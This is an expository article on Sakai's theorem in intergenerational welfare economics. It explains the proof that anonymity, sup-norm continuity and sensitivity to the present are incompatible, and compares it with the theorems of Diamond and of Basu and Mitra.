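# Sakai's theorem on equal treatment of generations and sensitivity to the present

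## What does it mean to rank infinite futures fairly?

Sakai's theorem is a 2003 result in welfare economics, which studies when one state of society is better than another. It concerns futures that have no last generation. The theorem shows that ranking such futures from worse to better without favouring any generation because of its date conflicts with other properties that look just as reasonable. Stating the conflict exactly requires a few terms, which economists and philosophers working on the long-term future largely share.

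### Streams and rankings

A utility stream is an infinite list (x1, x2, x3, ...) in which x1 is the welfare of the first generation, x2 that of the second, and so on. The numbers here lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For example, a country might choose between fishing its waters hard now and letting the stocks recover. Fishing hard might lead to the stream (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, ...), and letting the stocks recover might lead to (0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, ...). Writing futures this way assumes that welfare fits on a single scale and that one generation's level is comparable with another's. It also leaves out everything else about a generation, including its size.

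The human future probably isn't endless, but the assumption that it is goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey supposed that the community "goes on for ever" to work out how much of its income a nation should save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives a good reason for this assumption. A planner who stops the calculation at some year T still has to decide how much to leave behind in case the world continues, which requires considering how life after T might go. Any later cut-off raises the same difficulty.

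Another argument for the infinite model is the size of the future. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years with a steady population of 1.1 billion. On those figures, about a million people would live in the future for every person alive now. That ratio is finite, so it supports the infinite model only as an approximation. The argument about cut-offs seems stronger because it does not depend on how long humanity lasts.

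Futures with infinitely many generations can't always be ranked by total welfare, as finite ones can. The welfare streams (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, ...) both add up to infinity, although the second is plainly better. Ramsey got round this by adding up shortfalls from "Bliss", the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, and looking for the path with the smallest total shortfall. This works for a community that reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough, but it can't rank the two constant streams above, because their shortfalls from 1 also add up to infinity.

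Sakai's theorem belongs to the axiomatic approach. Researchers using this approach list properties that a good ranking should have (the axioms) and examine whether any ranking has them all, rather than starting with a formula.

A ranking here is a binary relation that specifies, for any two streams x and y, whether x is at least as good as y. If x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, x is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

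People often take a ranking to be transitive and complete as well. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. This rules out cycles in which x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Completeness requires that every two streams be comparable. A ranking can be transitive without being complete. Suppose x counts as at least as good as y exactly when no generation is worse off in x. This relation is transitive, but it leaves the two fishing policies incomparable, because the first generation does better under one and every other generation does better under the other.

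A social welfare function assigns each stream a real number, so the ranking it produces is complete and transitive, like the ordering of the numbers. An impossibility theorem is stronger when it assumes less about the ranking. A theorem that covers only social welfare functions leaves open whether a ranking that no such function represents could satisfy its conditions, and one that covers only complete rankings leaves open whether an incomplete ranking could.

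### Equal treatment

Swapping the first two generations in the welfare stream (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, ...) gives (0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, ...). The welfare levels are the same and only their dates have changed. The axiom of anonymity requires these two streams to be ranked as equally good. It covers every finite rearrangement, which *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024) defines as a one-to-one reshuffling of the generations that leaves everyone after some date in place. That date can be arbitrarily late, so anonymity also applies to a swap between the first generation and the ten-thousandth.

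The ethical motive for the axiom is older than the axiom itself. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked how far we should consider posterity when its interests seem to conflict with ours. He answered that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives makes no difference to the value of that person's happiness. He allowed one exception, which is that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are more uncertain. The exception doesn't apply here, because a utility stream specifies what each generation gets. The only remaining reason to give the thousandth generation less weight is its position in the list.

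According to Suzumura and Shinotsuka's *Axiomatic Approaches to Intergenerational Equity* (2004), the economist Arthur Pigou turned Sidgwick's criticism into a principle of equity between generations. Under this principle, generations should not be treated differently because of the order in which they appear.

Ramsey put the point more harshly, writing that to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness ...". He illustrated discounting with a rate at which enjoyment now counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment in a hundred years, and four times as much as in two hundred. Although this rate is only about 0.7 per cent a year, it makes an enjoyment a thousand years away count for less than a thousandth of the same enjoyment today.

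Ramsey was perhaps less settled on this than the famous sentence suggests. The second part of the same paper works out optimal saving with a discount rate after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* also quote a talk he gave to a private Cambridge society in 1925, in which he remarked that the world will one day cool and everything die, but that the present value of this at compound interest is almost nothing. Whether he had changed his mind by 1928 is unclear. The later division of opinion runs roughly by discipline, with economists tending to favour some discounting of future welfare and philosophers tending to reject it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers this as a wild generalisation.)

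Anonymity is a weaker requirement than Sidgwick's utilitarianism because it does not require adding up welfare. Maximin, the rule that judges a stream by the welfare of its worst-off generation (strictly, by the infimum, the greatest number that no generation falls below), also satisfies anonymity, since reordering the generations does not change the lowest level. Anonymity also does not favour equality. It makes (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) equally good, but implies nothing about how either compares with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, ...).

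### Pareto, and why the rearrangements are finite

Equal treatment is usually paired with the Pareto principle, the idea that improvements count. The principle has a strong and a weak version. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better than another if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, so raising only the first entry of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...) to 0.7 is an improvement. Weak Pareto applies only when every generation is better off. It ranks (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, ...) above (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...), but does not determine whether a gain to the first generation alone is an improvement. Every ranking that satisfies the strong version also satisfies the weak one.

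With infinitely many generations, even weak Pareto rules out maximin. Every generation is better off in the stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) than in (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), so the first stream is better under weak Pareto. Maximin ranks the two equally, because the entries of the first stream fall towards 0 and no positive number is below all of them.

Now it becomes possible to see why anonymity stops at finite rearrangements. Strong anonymity is the same requirement without the stopping date, so that infinitely many generations may move at once. It sounds like a more thorough version of the same fairness. But consider the stream

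(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

Move the welfare of the third generation to the second, and that of every later odd-numbered generation two places earlier. To make room, move the welfare of every even-numbered generation two places later. Each level has gone to exactly one new place and every place is filled, and the result is

(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

The second generation has gone from 0 to 1 and nobody has lost anything. Under strong Pareto the new stream is better, but under strong anonymity the two are equally good, so no ranking can satisfy both. Shifting the levels the other way turns the same starting stream into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), where the first generation has gone from 1 to 0 and nobody has gained. Asheim and colleagues, who credit the conflict to Luc Van Liedekerke and Luc Lauwers, use the two shifts to show that if one can look for improvements under any matching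 of generations, the original stream comes out both better and worse than itself.

A finite rearrangement cannot do this. If it moves only the first t generations, their total welfare stays the same, so one of them can gain only if another loses. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that anonymity and strong Pareto are compatible.

Ordinary anonymity covers only finite rearrangements, so it does not imply that (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good, though many people would want to call them equal. Getting from one to the other means moving every generation. Lauwers's fixed-step anonymity is a compromise that allows infinitely many moves, provided they stay within consecutive blocks of some fixed length. It permits swapping the first generation with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and it is still compatible with strong Pareto.

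Asheim and colleagues think the problem is strong Pareto instead. Climate policy, for example, affects who has children and when, so the fifth place in one stream generally holds different people from the fifth place in another. Saying that "nobody is worse off" then requires matching different people with one another, and there is no natural way to do that. On this view the positions in the list are only labels, and strong anonymity is the right form of impartiality. This is a serious objection to reading strong Pareto as a principle about benefits to particular people. It is weaker if the entries stand for generations as such, which is how the literature on utility streams usually reads them.

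Finite anonymity is the more useful axiom for an impossibility theorem. Any ranking that satisfies strong anonymity also satisfies finite anonymity, so a theorem that assumes only the finite version applies whichever version one accepts.

### Nearly identical futures

The remaining idea is that a ranking should not depend on very small differences in welfare. Making this precise requires a measure of how far apart two streams are. The sup distance is the largest difference in welfare for any single generation. Between (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, ...) it is 0.01. If only one generation's welfare changes, from 0.5 to 1, the distance is 0.5, however remote that generation is. Infinitely many differences may have no largest member, in which case the distance is their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For example, the differences 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach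 1 without reaching it, so the distance is 1.

This way of measuring distance gives a difference the same weight however late it occurs. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, illustrate this with a stream that is 1 at one date and 0 at all others. Its sup distance from the all-zero stream is 1, no matter how late the date. Under a different notion of closeness, which compares streams one date at a time, the stream approaches the all-zero stream as the 1 moves to later dates. Andrade and colleagues show that this notion goes with rankings that disregard all sufficiently remote generations, so someone who cares about equal treatment has reason to prefer the sup distance.

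Sup-norm continuity then requires that if a sequence of streams approaches x in sup distance, and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as y, x is also at least as good as y. The same must hold with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good".

A ranking can fail by being too sensitive to tiny changes in welfare. Suppose a ranking places every stream in which some generation has welfare 0 below every stream in which none does. Suppose also that, among streams without zeros, it ranks (a, 1, 1, 1, ...) above the dismal stream (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, ...) for every positive a, however small. When a reaches 0, the order reverses and universal misery ranks above near-universal perfection, even though the change in the first generation's welfare can be too small to measure.

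The main argument for continuity is that estimates of welfare are rough, and a ranking that an imperceptible error can reverse is hard to use or believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry goes further and finds no convincing arguments against continuity. It grants that John Rawls's theory of justice gives some goods absolute priority over others, but holds that the theory would lose little by allowing small trade-offs.

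Continuity is also a less neutral assumption here than it is for short lists of numbers. Andrade and colleagues quote Svensson's remark that in this setting it "also reflects a value judgement". The usual ways of measuring distance agree about which sequences of outcomes approach which when there are finitely many generations, but not when there are infinitely many. Taking 0.01 from every generation for ever is a small change in sup distance, because no single generation loses much, but the total loss is infinite. So "too small to notice" describes each generation's loss separately, and a critic of sup-norm continuity can reasonably reply that the losses should count together.

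A ranking can be continuous in the sup distance and still be unfair. A discounted sum of welfare, with weights that shrink over time and add up to 1, is continuous in this sense because it changes by at most 0.01 when no generation's welfare changes by more than 0.01. But it violates anonymity, since swapping the welfare of two generations changes the sum if their weights and welfare levels differ.

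### Sakai's question

Impossibility results about infinite populations mostly come from the tension between Pareto and anonymity, the equal treatment of generations, according to Pivato and Fleurbaey's (2024) survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*. Toyotaka Sakai asked whether anonymity and continuity also conflict with conditions other than Pareto. In *An axiomatic approach to intergenerational equity* (*Social Choice and Welfare*, 2003), he showed that they conflict with a preference for balanced distributions over lopsided ones. A few months later, in *Intergenerational preferences and sensitivity to the present* (*Economics Bulletin*, 2003), he showed that no ranking with anonymity and sup-norm continuity can be sensitive to the present, meaning always responsive in at least some way to the welfare of the earliest generations.

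## What did Sakai prove, and why is it true?

Sensitivity to the present requires very little of a ranking. In what follows, (h | T) is the stream with head h followed by tail T. As Estevan and colleagues define the axiom, for every stream x there must be a date t and two heads h and k, each covering the first t generations, such that (h | T) is strictly better than (k | T), where T is everything in x after date t.

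The axiom requires only one such pair of heads for each tail. The heads can cover one generation or a thousand, and the pair can differ from tail to tail. The better head need not contain more welfare, so even a perverse ranking on which it is always better for the first generation to be miserable would satisfy the axiom. Strong Pareto implies the axiom because it makes (1 | T) better than (0 | T) for every tail T. Diamond's theorem assumes strong Pareto, so it is a special case of Sakai's.

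Sakai proved in an *Economics Bulletin* paper that no binary relation on streams with welfare levels between 0 and 1 satisfies anonymity, sup-norm continuity and sensitivity to the present. To prove this, it is enough to find one stream for which, wherever we cut it, anonymity and continuity together make all heads of that length equally good when followed by the rest of the stream.

### A tail on which no head matters

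Consider the tail

T = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, ...).

The stream consists of an infinite sequence of grids, each rising from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The steps are 1 in the first grid, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. (Estevan and colleagues use nearly the same stream to illustrate a point about convergence.) Suppose the first generation has welfare 0, and we want to know whether raising it to 1 would be better.

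The grid with steps of 0.25 shows what happens. Leaving out the rest of the tail, which stays the same throughout, the stream is

(0 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1).

Now move the 1 at the end of the grid to the first generation, and move every other level one place later:

(1 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75).

This is a finite rearrangement, so by anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. Compare it with the stream in which the first generation has 1 and the tail is the original T:

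(1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1).

The two streams differ only in the last four places shown, by 0.25 in each. So a stream exactly as good as (0 | T) lies within 0.25 of (1 | T).

Doing the same with the grid whose steps are 1/n gives a stream within 1/n of (1 | T). Since T contains such a grid for every n, there is a sequence of streams that are exactly as good as (0 | T) and that approach (1 | T) in sup distance. Each stream in the sequence is both at least as good and at most as good as (0 | T), so by continuity the same is true of (1 | T). The two futures are therefore equally good, even though the first generation has the worst possible life in one and the best in the other, and everyone else's life is the same in both.

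In the rearrangement with steps of 0.25, the first generation gains 1 and four later generations lose 0.25 each. With steps of 1/n, n later generations lose 1/n each. The total loss is always 1, but it is spread over more generations as n grows, and the largest individual loss shrinks towards zero. Sup distance measures only that largest loss, so a critic of sup-norm continuity will want to reject the proof at this step.

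The same method works for any two welfare levels a and b, using only the grid points between them. If a is below b, a moves to the place of the lowest of these points, each point moves to the place of the next one up, and the highest moves to the first generation. The first generation then has a level within 1/n of b, and no other generation's level has changed by more than 1/n. If b is below a, the levels move in the opposite direction.

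For longer heads, one can make all the changes in a single finite rearrangement. To get from (0, 1 | T) to (1, 0.5 | T), for example, one can use the grid with steps of 1/n to change the first generation's welfare and the next finer grid to change the second's. The rearranged stream lies within 1/n of (1, 0.5 | T), and continuity then applies as before. A head of t generations needs t separate grids, and T contains infinitely many. Changing one generation at a time would show that (0, 1 | T) is as good as (1, 1 | T), and that (1, 1 | T) is as good as (1, 0.5 | T), but combining these results requires transitivity, which the theorem does not assume.

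So any two heads of the same length are equally good when T follows them. Starting the tail at a later date doesn't change this, because it removes only finitely many grids and leaves infinitely many finer ones. If T is the stream x in the definition, then no date and pair of heads meet the requirement, which proves the theorem.

### How little the proof assumes

Estevan and colleagues restate the theorem for transitive rankings, but Sakai's own version covers any binary relation. The proof doesn't need transitivity because, for each pair of heads, it compares every stream in the sequence with one fixed stream and never has to link one comparison to another.

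*Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of a ranking that is not transitive. In this ranking, x is at least as good as y unless every generation is better off in y by at least some fixed positive amount. A constant stream of 0.4 is then at least as good as (0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, ...), which is at least as good as a constant stream of 0.8. Yet the constant 0.4 is worse than the constant 0.8. The relation is complete, anonymous and continuous and, as Sakai's theorem implies, it is not sensitive to the present. It ranks two streams equally whenever they differ only in the head, because later generations are equally well off in both.

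Allowing some streams to be incomparable doesn't avoid the problem either. Anonymity makes (0 | T) comparable with all its finite rearrangements, and continuity extends the comparison to their limit. A ranking can therefore leave many other pairs of streams unranked, but it must compare (0 | T) with (1 | T).

This matters for Suzumura and Shinotsuka's suggestion that Diamond's other requirements are easy to satisfy once one gives up completeness. One of their examples is the grading principle, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes formulated and the economist Amartya Sen refined. It ranks x at least as high as y when x gives every generation at least as much as some finite rearrangement of y does. This ranking is incomplete and satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. But it violates sup-norm continuity, because it ranks (1 | T) strictly above (0 | T) even though rearrangements of (0 | T) come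 as close to (1 | T) as one likes. So the suggestion is right about fairness and Pareto but wrong about continuity, at least in the form that Diamond and Sakai use.

Half of continuity is enough for the proof. Suppose we keep only the requirement that a limit of streams at least as good as y is itself at least as good as y. The rearrangements above then show that (1 | T) is at least as good as (0 | T). For the reverse comparison, start from (1 | T) and move the 0 at the beginning of a grid to the first generation, the rest of the grid one place earlier, and the first generation's 1 to the end. With steps of 0.25, this turns

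(1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) into (0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1),

which is within 0.25 of (0 | T). Finer grids bring it closer, so (0 | T) is at least as good as (1 | T) as well. The other half of continuity also works on its own, by the same reasoning with "at most as good".

The grids' regular pattern is convenient but unnecessary. The proof works for any tail whose values are dense between 0 and 1, meaning that every interval in that range, however short, contains some of them. The values can come in any order, because a finite rearrangement can pick them out wherever they are. The tail would have this property with probability one if each generation's welfare were an independent random draw from the whole range, but would lack it if welfare rose steadily towards some limit. If the values are dense only between 0.4 and 0.6, two heads are equally good whenever they differ only within that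 band, but the ranking may still depend on other differences.

The proof does need a continuous scale of welfare. If 0 and 1 were the only possible levels, any two different streams would be at distance 1 from each other. A sequence of streams could then approach another stream only by eventually equalling it, so the continuity assumption would rule nothing out.

### Why the axiom covers every tail

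The theorem depends heavily on the words "for every stream" in the definition. Maximin, which ranks streams by their infimum, satisfies both anonymity and sup-norm continuity. It is continuous because if no generation's welfare changes by more than 0.01, the infimum can't change by more than 0.01 either. Maximin is also sometimes sensitive to the first generation. When everyone later has 1, lowering the first generation from 1 to 0 lowers the infimum from 1 to 0, so (1 | 1, 1, 1, ...) is strictly better than (0 | 1, 1, 1, ...). Maximin is sensitive in the same way with any tail whose infimum is above 0, but not with the tail T, because some later generations in T already have 0 and no head can change the infimum.

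Other anonymous and continuous rankings are less responsive than this. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) examines the rule that ranks streams by their long-run average welfare. Under this rule, no head affects the ranking, because finitely many generations have no effect on an average over infinitely many.

A contrived rule does better than maximin. It ranks streams by a weighted sum of gaps, one for each rational number q between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. The gap for q is the distance from q to the nearest welfare level anywhere in the stream (strictly, the infimum of the distances). The rule is anonymous, because reordering the generations changes none of the gaps, and it is continuous for the same reason as maximin. It is also sensitive to the present at every tail whose values are not dense. Such a tail leaves some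 interval empty, so a head with a level inside that interval gives a smaller total than a head that only repeats levels already in the tail.

Nobody should choose policies with this ranking, because it has nothing to do with making people better off. But it shows that anonymity and continuity rule out sensitivity only at the dense tails. A defender of the two axioms could reply that such futures are peculiar, since welfare has to keep returning to every part of the scale forever. I think this reply has some force against the formal result, but it doesn't much help someone who wants a usable ranking.

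Maximin, the most familiar candidate, can be sensitive to the first generation only when that generation is among the worst off.

### A preference for balance

Sakai came to this result from a question about fairness. Sakai's earlier paper in *Social Choice and Welfare* starts from the fact that anonymity does not favour equality. For example, anonymity doesn't require a ranking to place the balanced stream (0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, ...) above the lopsided streams (0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, ...). An anonymous ranking could still favour large sacrifices by some generations for others, as long as it didn't matter which generations made them.

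Sakai's remedy was an axiom called distributive fairness semiconvexity. Let x be a stream and x′ a finite rearrangement of it that differs from x. For a number s strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture sx + (1 − s)x′ gives each generation s times its welfare in x plus 1 − s times its welfare in x′. The axiom requires this mixture to be strictly better than both x and x′ for some s, and the strong version requires this for every s. Mixing the lopsided streams above with s = 1/2 produces the balanced one. Only the strong version guarantees that the balanced stream is better than both, since the ordinary version could be satisfied by a different s.

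Sakai proves two contrasting theorems. The first, Theorem 1, is that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies anonymity, strong distributive fairness semiconvexity and strong Pareto. Estevan and colleagues describe how to construct one. They first apply a strictly concave function, such as the square root, to each generation's welfare, so that an extra unit counts for less the more a generation already has. They then compare the running totals of the two streams from some date onwards, and extend the resulting incomplete ranking to a complete one. In the example, the square roots for the first two generations add up to about 1.34 in the lopsided streams and 1.41 in the balanced one, so the balanced stream is better.

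Theorem 2 shows that adding sup-norm continuity makes the axioms incompatible. No binary relation satisfies it together with anonymity and distributive fairness semiconvexity, even with the ordinary version of semiconvexity and without any Pareto axiom. Dropping the requirement that improvements always count therefore doesn't remove the conflict, because a preference for balance is enough to cause it.

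Theorem 2 follows quickly from the later result. For any tail T, swapping the first two generations of the stream (0, 1 | T) gives (1, 0 | T). By semiconvexity, some mixture of the two, (1 − s, s | T), is strictly better than (0, 1 | T). The mixture and (0, 1 | T) differ only in their heads, and T was arbitrary, so the ranking is sensitive to the present. By the *Economics Bulletin* theorem, it therefore cannot be both anonymous and continuous. The earlier paper allowed welfare levels above 1, but the argument still holds because a ranking of the larger set of streams also ranks those between 0 and 1.

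Suzumura and Shinotsuka found the two theorems interesting but the axiom unconvincing. They thought requiring mixtures to be better introduced egalitarianism too directly and had little economic motivation. They preferred the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, a standard condition in the measurement of inequality. Under this principle, moving some welfare from a better-off generation to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the recipient doesn't end up better off than the giver.

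The criticism is fair about the motivation, but changing the axiom does not avoid the impossibility. The transfer principle makes (0.5, 0.5 | T) better than (0, 1 | T) for every tail T, so it too implies sensitivity to the present. Suzumura and Shinotsuka themselves proved, without assuming anonymity, that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies the transfer principle, strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity. Their proof starts from (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and repeatedly splits the welfare evenly among more generations, first two, then four, then eight. Each transfer is an improvement, so every later stream is better than the first. But as in the grid argument, each generation's share shrinks toward zero, so the streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...) in sup distance. By continuity, (0, 0, 0, ...) is then at least as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), which contradicts strong Pareto.

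Hara and colleagues later removed the Pareto axiom as well, showing that the transfer principle conflicts with one-sided continuity for any relation without cycles of strict preference. Their proof uses a lemma from a 2006 paper by Sakai. The lemma provides a stream from which a series of equalising transfers, each an improvement, leads away and then back, as close to the starting point as one likes. If the equality principle also covers redistribution among any finite number of generations in a single step, the conflict arises even for relations with such cycles.

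## How does it differ from the theorems of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra?

The first result showing a conflict between equal treatment and continuity used strong Pareto instead of Sakai's axiom. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) examined what several sets of axioms imply about impatience, the preference for having good things earlier. One result, which Diamond credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with levels between 0 and 1 satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity.

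Diamond's theorem is a special case of Sakai's, since strong Pareto implies sensitivity to the present. Sakai's weaker premise extends the result to people who reject strong Pareto. Suppose someone thinks that welfare above a sufficient level, say 0.6, doesn't matter morally. Raising a generation from 0.7 to 0.8 is then no improvement, so Diamond's theorem doesn't apply directly (though it does if we leave out all levels above 0.6). Sakai's theorem still applies, because raising the first generation from 0 to 0.6 is always an improvement. Sakai's theorem adds more for egalitarians, because it covers rankings that satisfy only a preference for balance, to which Diamond's doesn't apply at all.

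### Weak Pareto

Weak Pareto, by contrast, does not imply sensitivity to the present. A counterexample is the ranking on which x is better than y exactly when every generation is better off in x, and all other pairs of different streams are incomparable. This ranking satisfies weak Pareto, but it never ranks (1 | T) above (0 | T), because no generation in the tail is better off.

Sakai's theorem leaves open whether anonymity and continuity are compatible with weak Pareto. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proved that they are not. Estevan and colleagues describe this result as a stronger version of Diamond's theorem.

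The rearrangements behind Sakai's theorem can also prove this one. Take a stream y whose levels are dense between 0 and 1 but never equal 1. Let x be a stream in which every generation is better off than in y, by an amount that shrinks towards zero at later dates. For example, the generation at date t could gain 1/(t + 1) of the difference between 1 and its level in y.

After some date, all the improvements are smaller than 0.01, and only finitely many generations come before that date. Each of these earlier generations can get its improvement from a separate group of later generations, whose members each lose less than 0.01, as in the grid argument. The result is a finite rearrangement of y that lies within 0.02 of x. Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers gives a sequence of rearrangements that approaches x. By anonymity, each rearrangement is exactly as good as y, so by continuity x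 is too, although everyone is better off in x.

### Basu and Mitra's theorem

All these results assume sup-norm continuity, which a critic can reasonably reject. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra replaced it with the assumption that a social welfare function represents the ranking. They proved that no social welfare function satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto, even if 0 and 1 are the only possible welfare levels (Theorem 1).

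The proof shows that such a function would need too many separate intervals on the number line. Start by listing the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order, for example 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, and match the first generation with the first number, the second with the second, and so on. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives a generation welfare 1 if its rational number is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream, except that the first generation to have 0 in x(p) now has 1. For p = 0.3, this gives

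x(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

Suppose W is a social welfare function with both properties. By strong Pareto, W(y(p)) is greater than W(x(p)), so each p has its own interval between these two numbers.

The next step is to show that the intervals for different values of p don't overlap. Compare y(0.3) with

x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...).

The second generation's rational number, 1/3, lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Swapping the first two generations of y(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is as good as y(0.3) by anonymity. No generation is better off in this stream than in x(0.45), and infinitely many are worse off, because infinitely many rational numbers lie between 0.3 and 0.45. So x(0.45) is better than y(0.3), and the whole interval for 0.45 lies above the interval for 0.3. The same reasoning works whenever p is smaller than q.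 If the generation that gained in y(p) already has 1 in x(q), the swap is unnecessary.

Every interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals contain the same one. But there are as many intervals as real numbers between 0 and 1, and the real numbers, unlike the rationals, cannot be listed. So W cannot exist.

Basu and Mitra's Theorem 2 uses a weaker Pareto axiom, which applies only when exactly one generation gains and no other generation's welfare changes, or when every generation gains. The impossibility still holds if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1.

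### Which welfare levels allow a function

With weaker Pareto axioms, whether a social welfare function can also satisfy anonymity depends on which welfare levels are possible. One such axiom, almost weak Pareto, makes x better than y if nobody is worse off in x and all but finitely many generations are better off. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that a function can satisfy both axioms exactly when the set of possible levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, continuing without end both upwards and downwards. Dubey and Mitra found the same condition for weak Pareto in 2011, so strengthening that axiom to almost weak Pareto places no further restriction on the levels.

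The levels ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... are ordered like the integers, so no function exists for any set that contains them, including the full range from 0 to 1. A function can still exist when there are infinitely many levels. For example, one exists if some levels rise from 0 towards 1/2 and the rest fall from 1 towards 1/2, because every selection of these levels has a lowest or a highest member.

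In the simplest case the levels are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks streams first by how many generations are at the lowest level, with fewer being better. If the counts are equal, it compares the next level, and so on up. Once infinitely many generations share a level, higher levels make no difference. With just two levels, 0 and 1, streams with fewer zeros are better, and all streams with infinitely many zeros are equally good. The function therefore ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) equally, which violates strong Pareto, as it must by Basu and Mitra's theorem.

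Axioms between the two Pareto axioms in strength allow a function only in limited cases. Dubey and Laguzzi cite a 2021 result on one such axiom, which requires gains to count whenever the share of generations that benefit tends to one in the long run. Under that axiom, a function exists only if there are finitely many welfare levels.

### Svensson's ranking

Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out a numerical scale, but a ranking may exist without one. Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) use almost the same proof in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*.

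They first group each stream with all its finite rearrangements and compare the groups by the grading principle, which leaves many of them incomparable. A theorem Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 shows that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one, but it gives no method for finding the missing comparisons.

In Greinecker and Nielsen's version, two streams are equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. If we drew every generation's welfare in two streams at random from between 0 and 1, one stream would be strictly better than the other with probability one. Such a ranking can't be continuous, for the same reason that the grading principle can't be.

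### Two generalisations of Diamond's theorem

Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's as well as from Sakai's. Suppose a complete and transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity. For any stream x, the stream that gives everyone 1 is at least as good as x, and the stream that gives everyone 0 is at most as good. By continuity, there is a level c from 0 to 1 such that giving everyone c is exactly as good as x. Strong Pareto allows only one such c, and using it as the score of x gives a social welfare function for the ranking. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, the ranking can't be anonymous.

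Sakai's theorem and Basu and Mitra's extend Diamond's in different directions, and neither implies the other. If 0 and 1 are the only welfare levels, continuity excludes no ranking, so Svensson's ranking satisfies all of Sakai's axioms. Basu and Mitra's theorem still holds in this case, because its proof uses only these two levels.

For the other direction, let welfare take any value from 0 to 1. Put two streams in the same class if they differ for only finitely many generations, and choose one stream r from each class as its reference. Score each stream x by adding up the differences x_t − r_t, where r is the reference for its class. Only finitely many of these differences are nonzero, so the total is finite.

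This score is anonymous, because a finite rearrangement of x stays in the same class and leaves the total welfare of the generations involved unchanged. It is also sensitive to the present at every tail, since (1 | T) scores 1 more than (0 | T). But it isn't continuous. With Sakai's dense tail, all the rearrangements of (0 | T) have the same score, while the stream they approach scores 1 more.

The score can also fall when infinitely many generations gain, because it compares streams in different classes through arbitrarily chosen references. Suppose the constant streams of 0 and of 1 are the references for their classes. Both then score 0, while (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) scores −1, less than the stream in which everyone has 0. Other references would correct this example, but by Basu and Mitra's theorem no choice of references corrects every such case. A numerical scale can therefore satisfy both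 anonymity and sensitivity to the present, if one accepts comparisons like this.

### Insensitivity to the present

Ruling out such comparisons brings the conflict back. A ranking is monotone if a stream never becomes worse when some generations' welfare rises and nobody's falls. Mitra studied monotone and anonymous rankings that are also stationary, meaning that if two streams give the first generation the same welfare, deleting that generation from both doesn't change how they compare. Mitra proved that if a social welfare function represents such a ranking, the ranking lacks a certain sensitivity to the welfare of any finite number of generations. Mitra calls this "insensitivity to the present".

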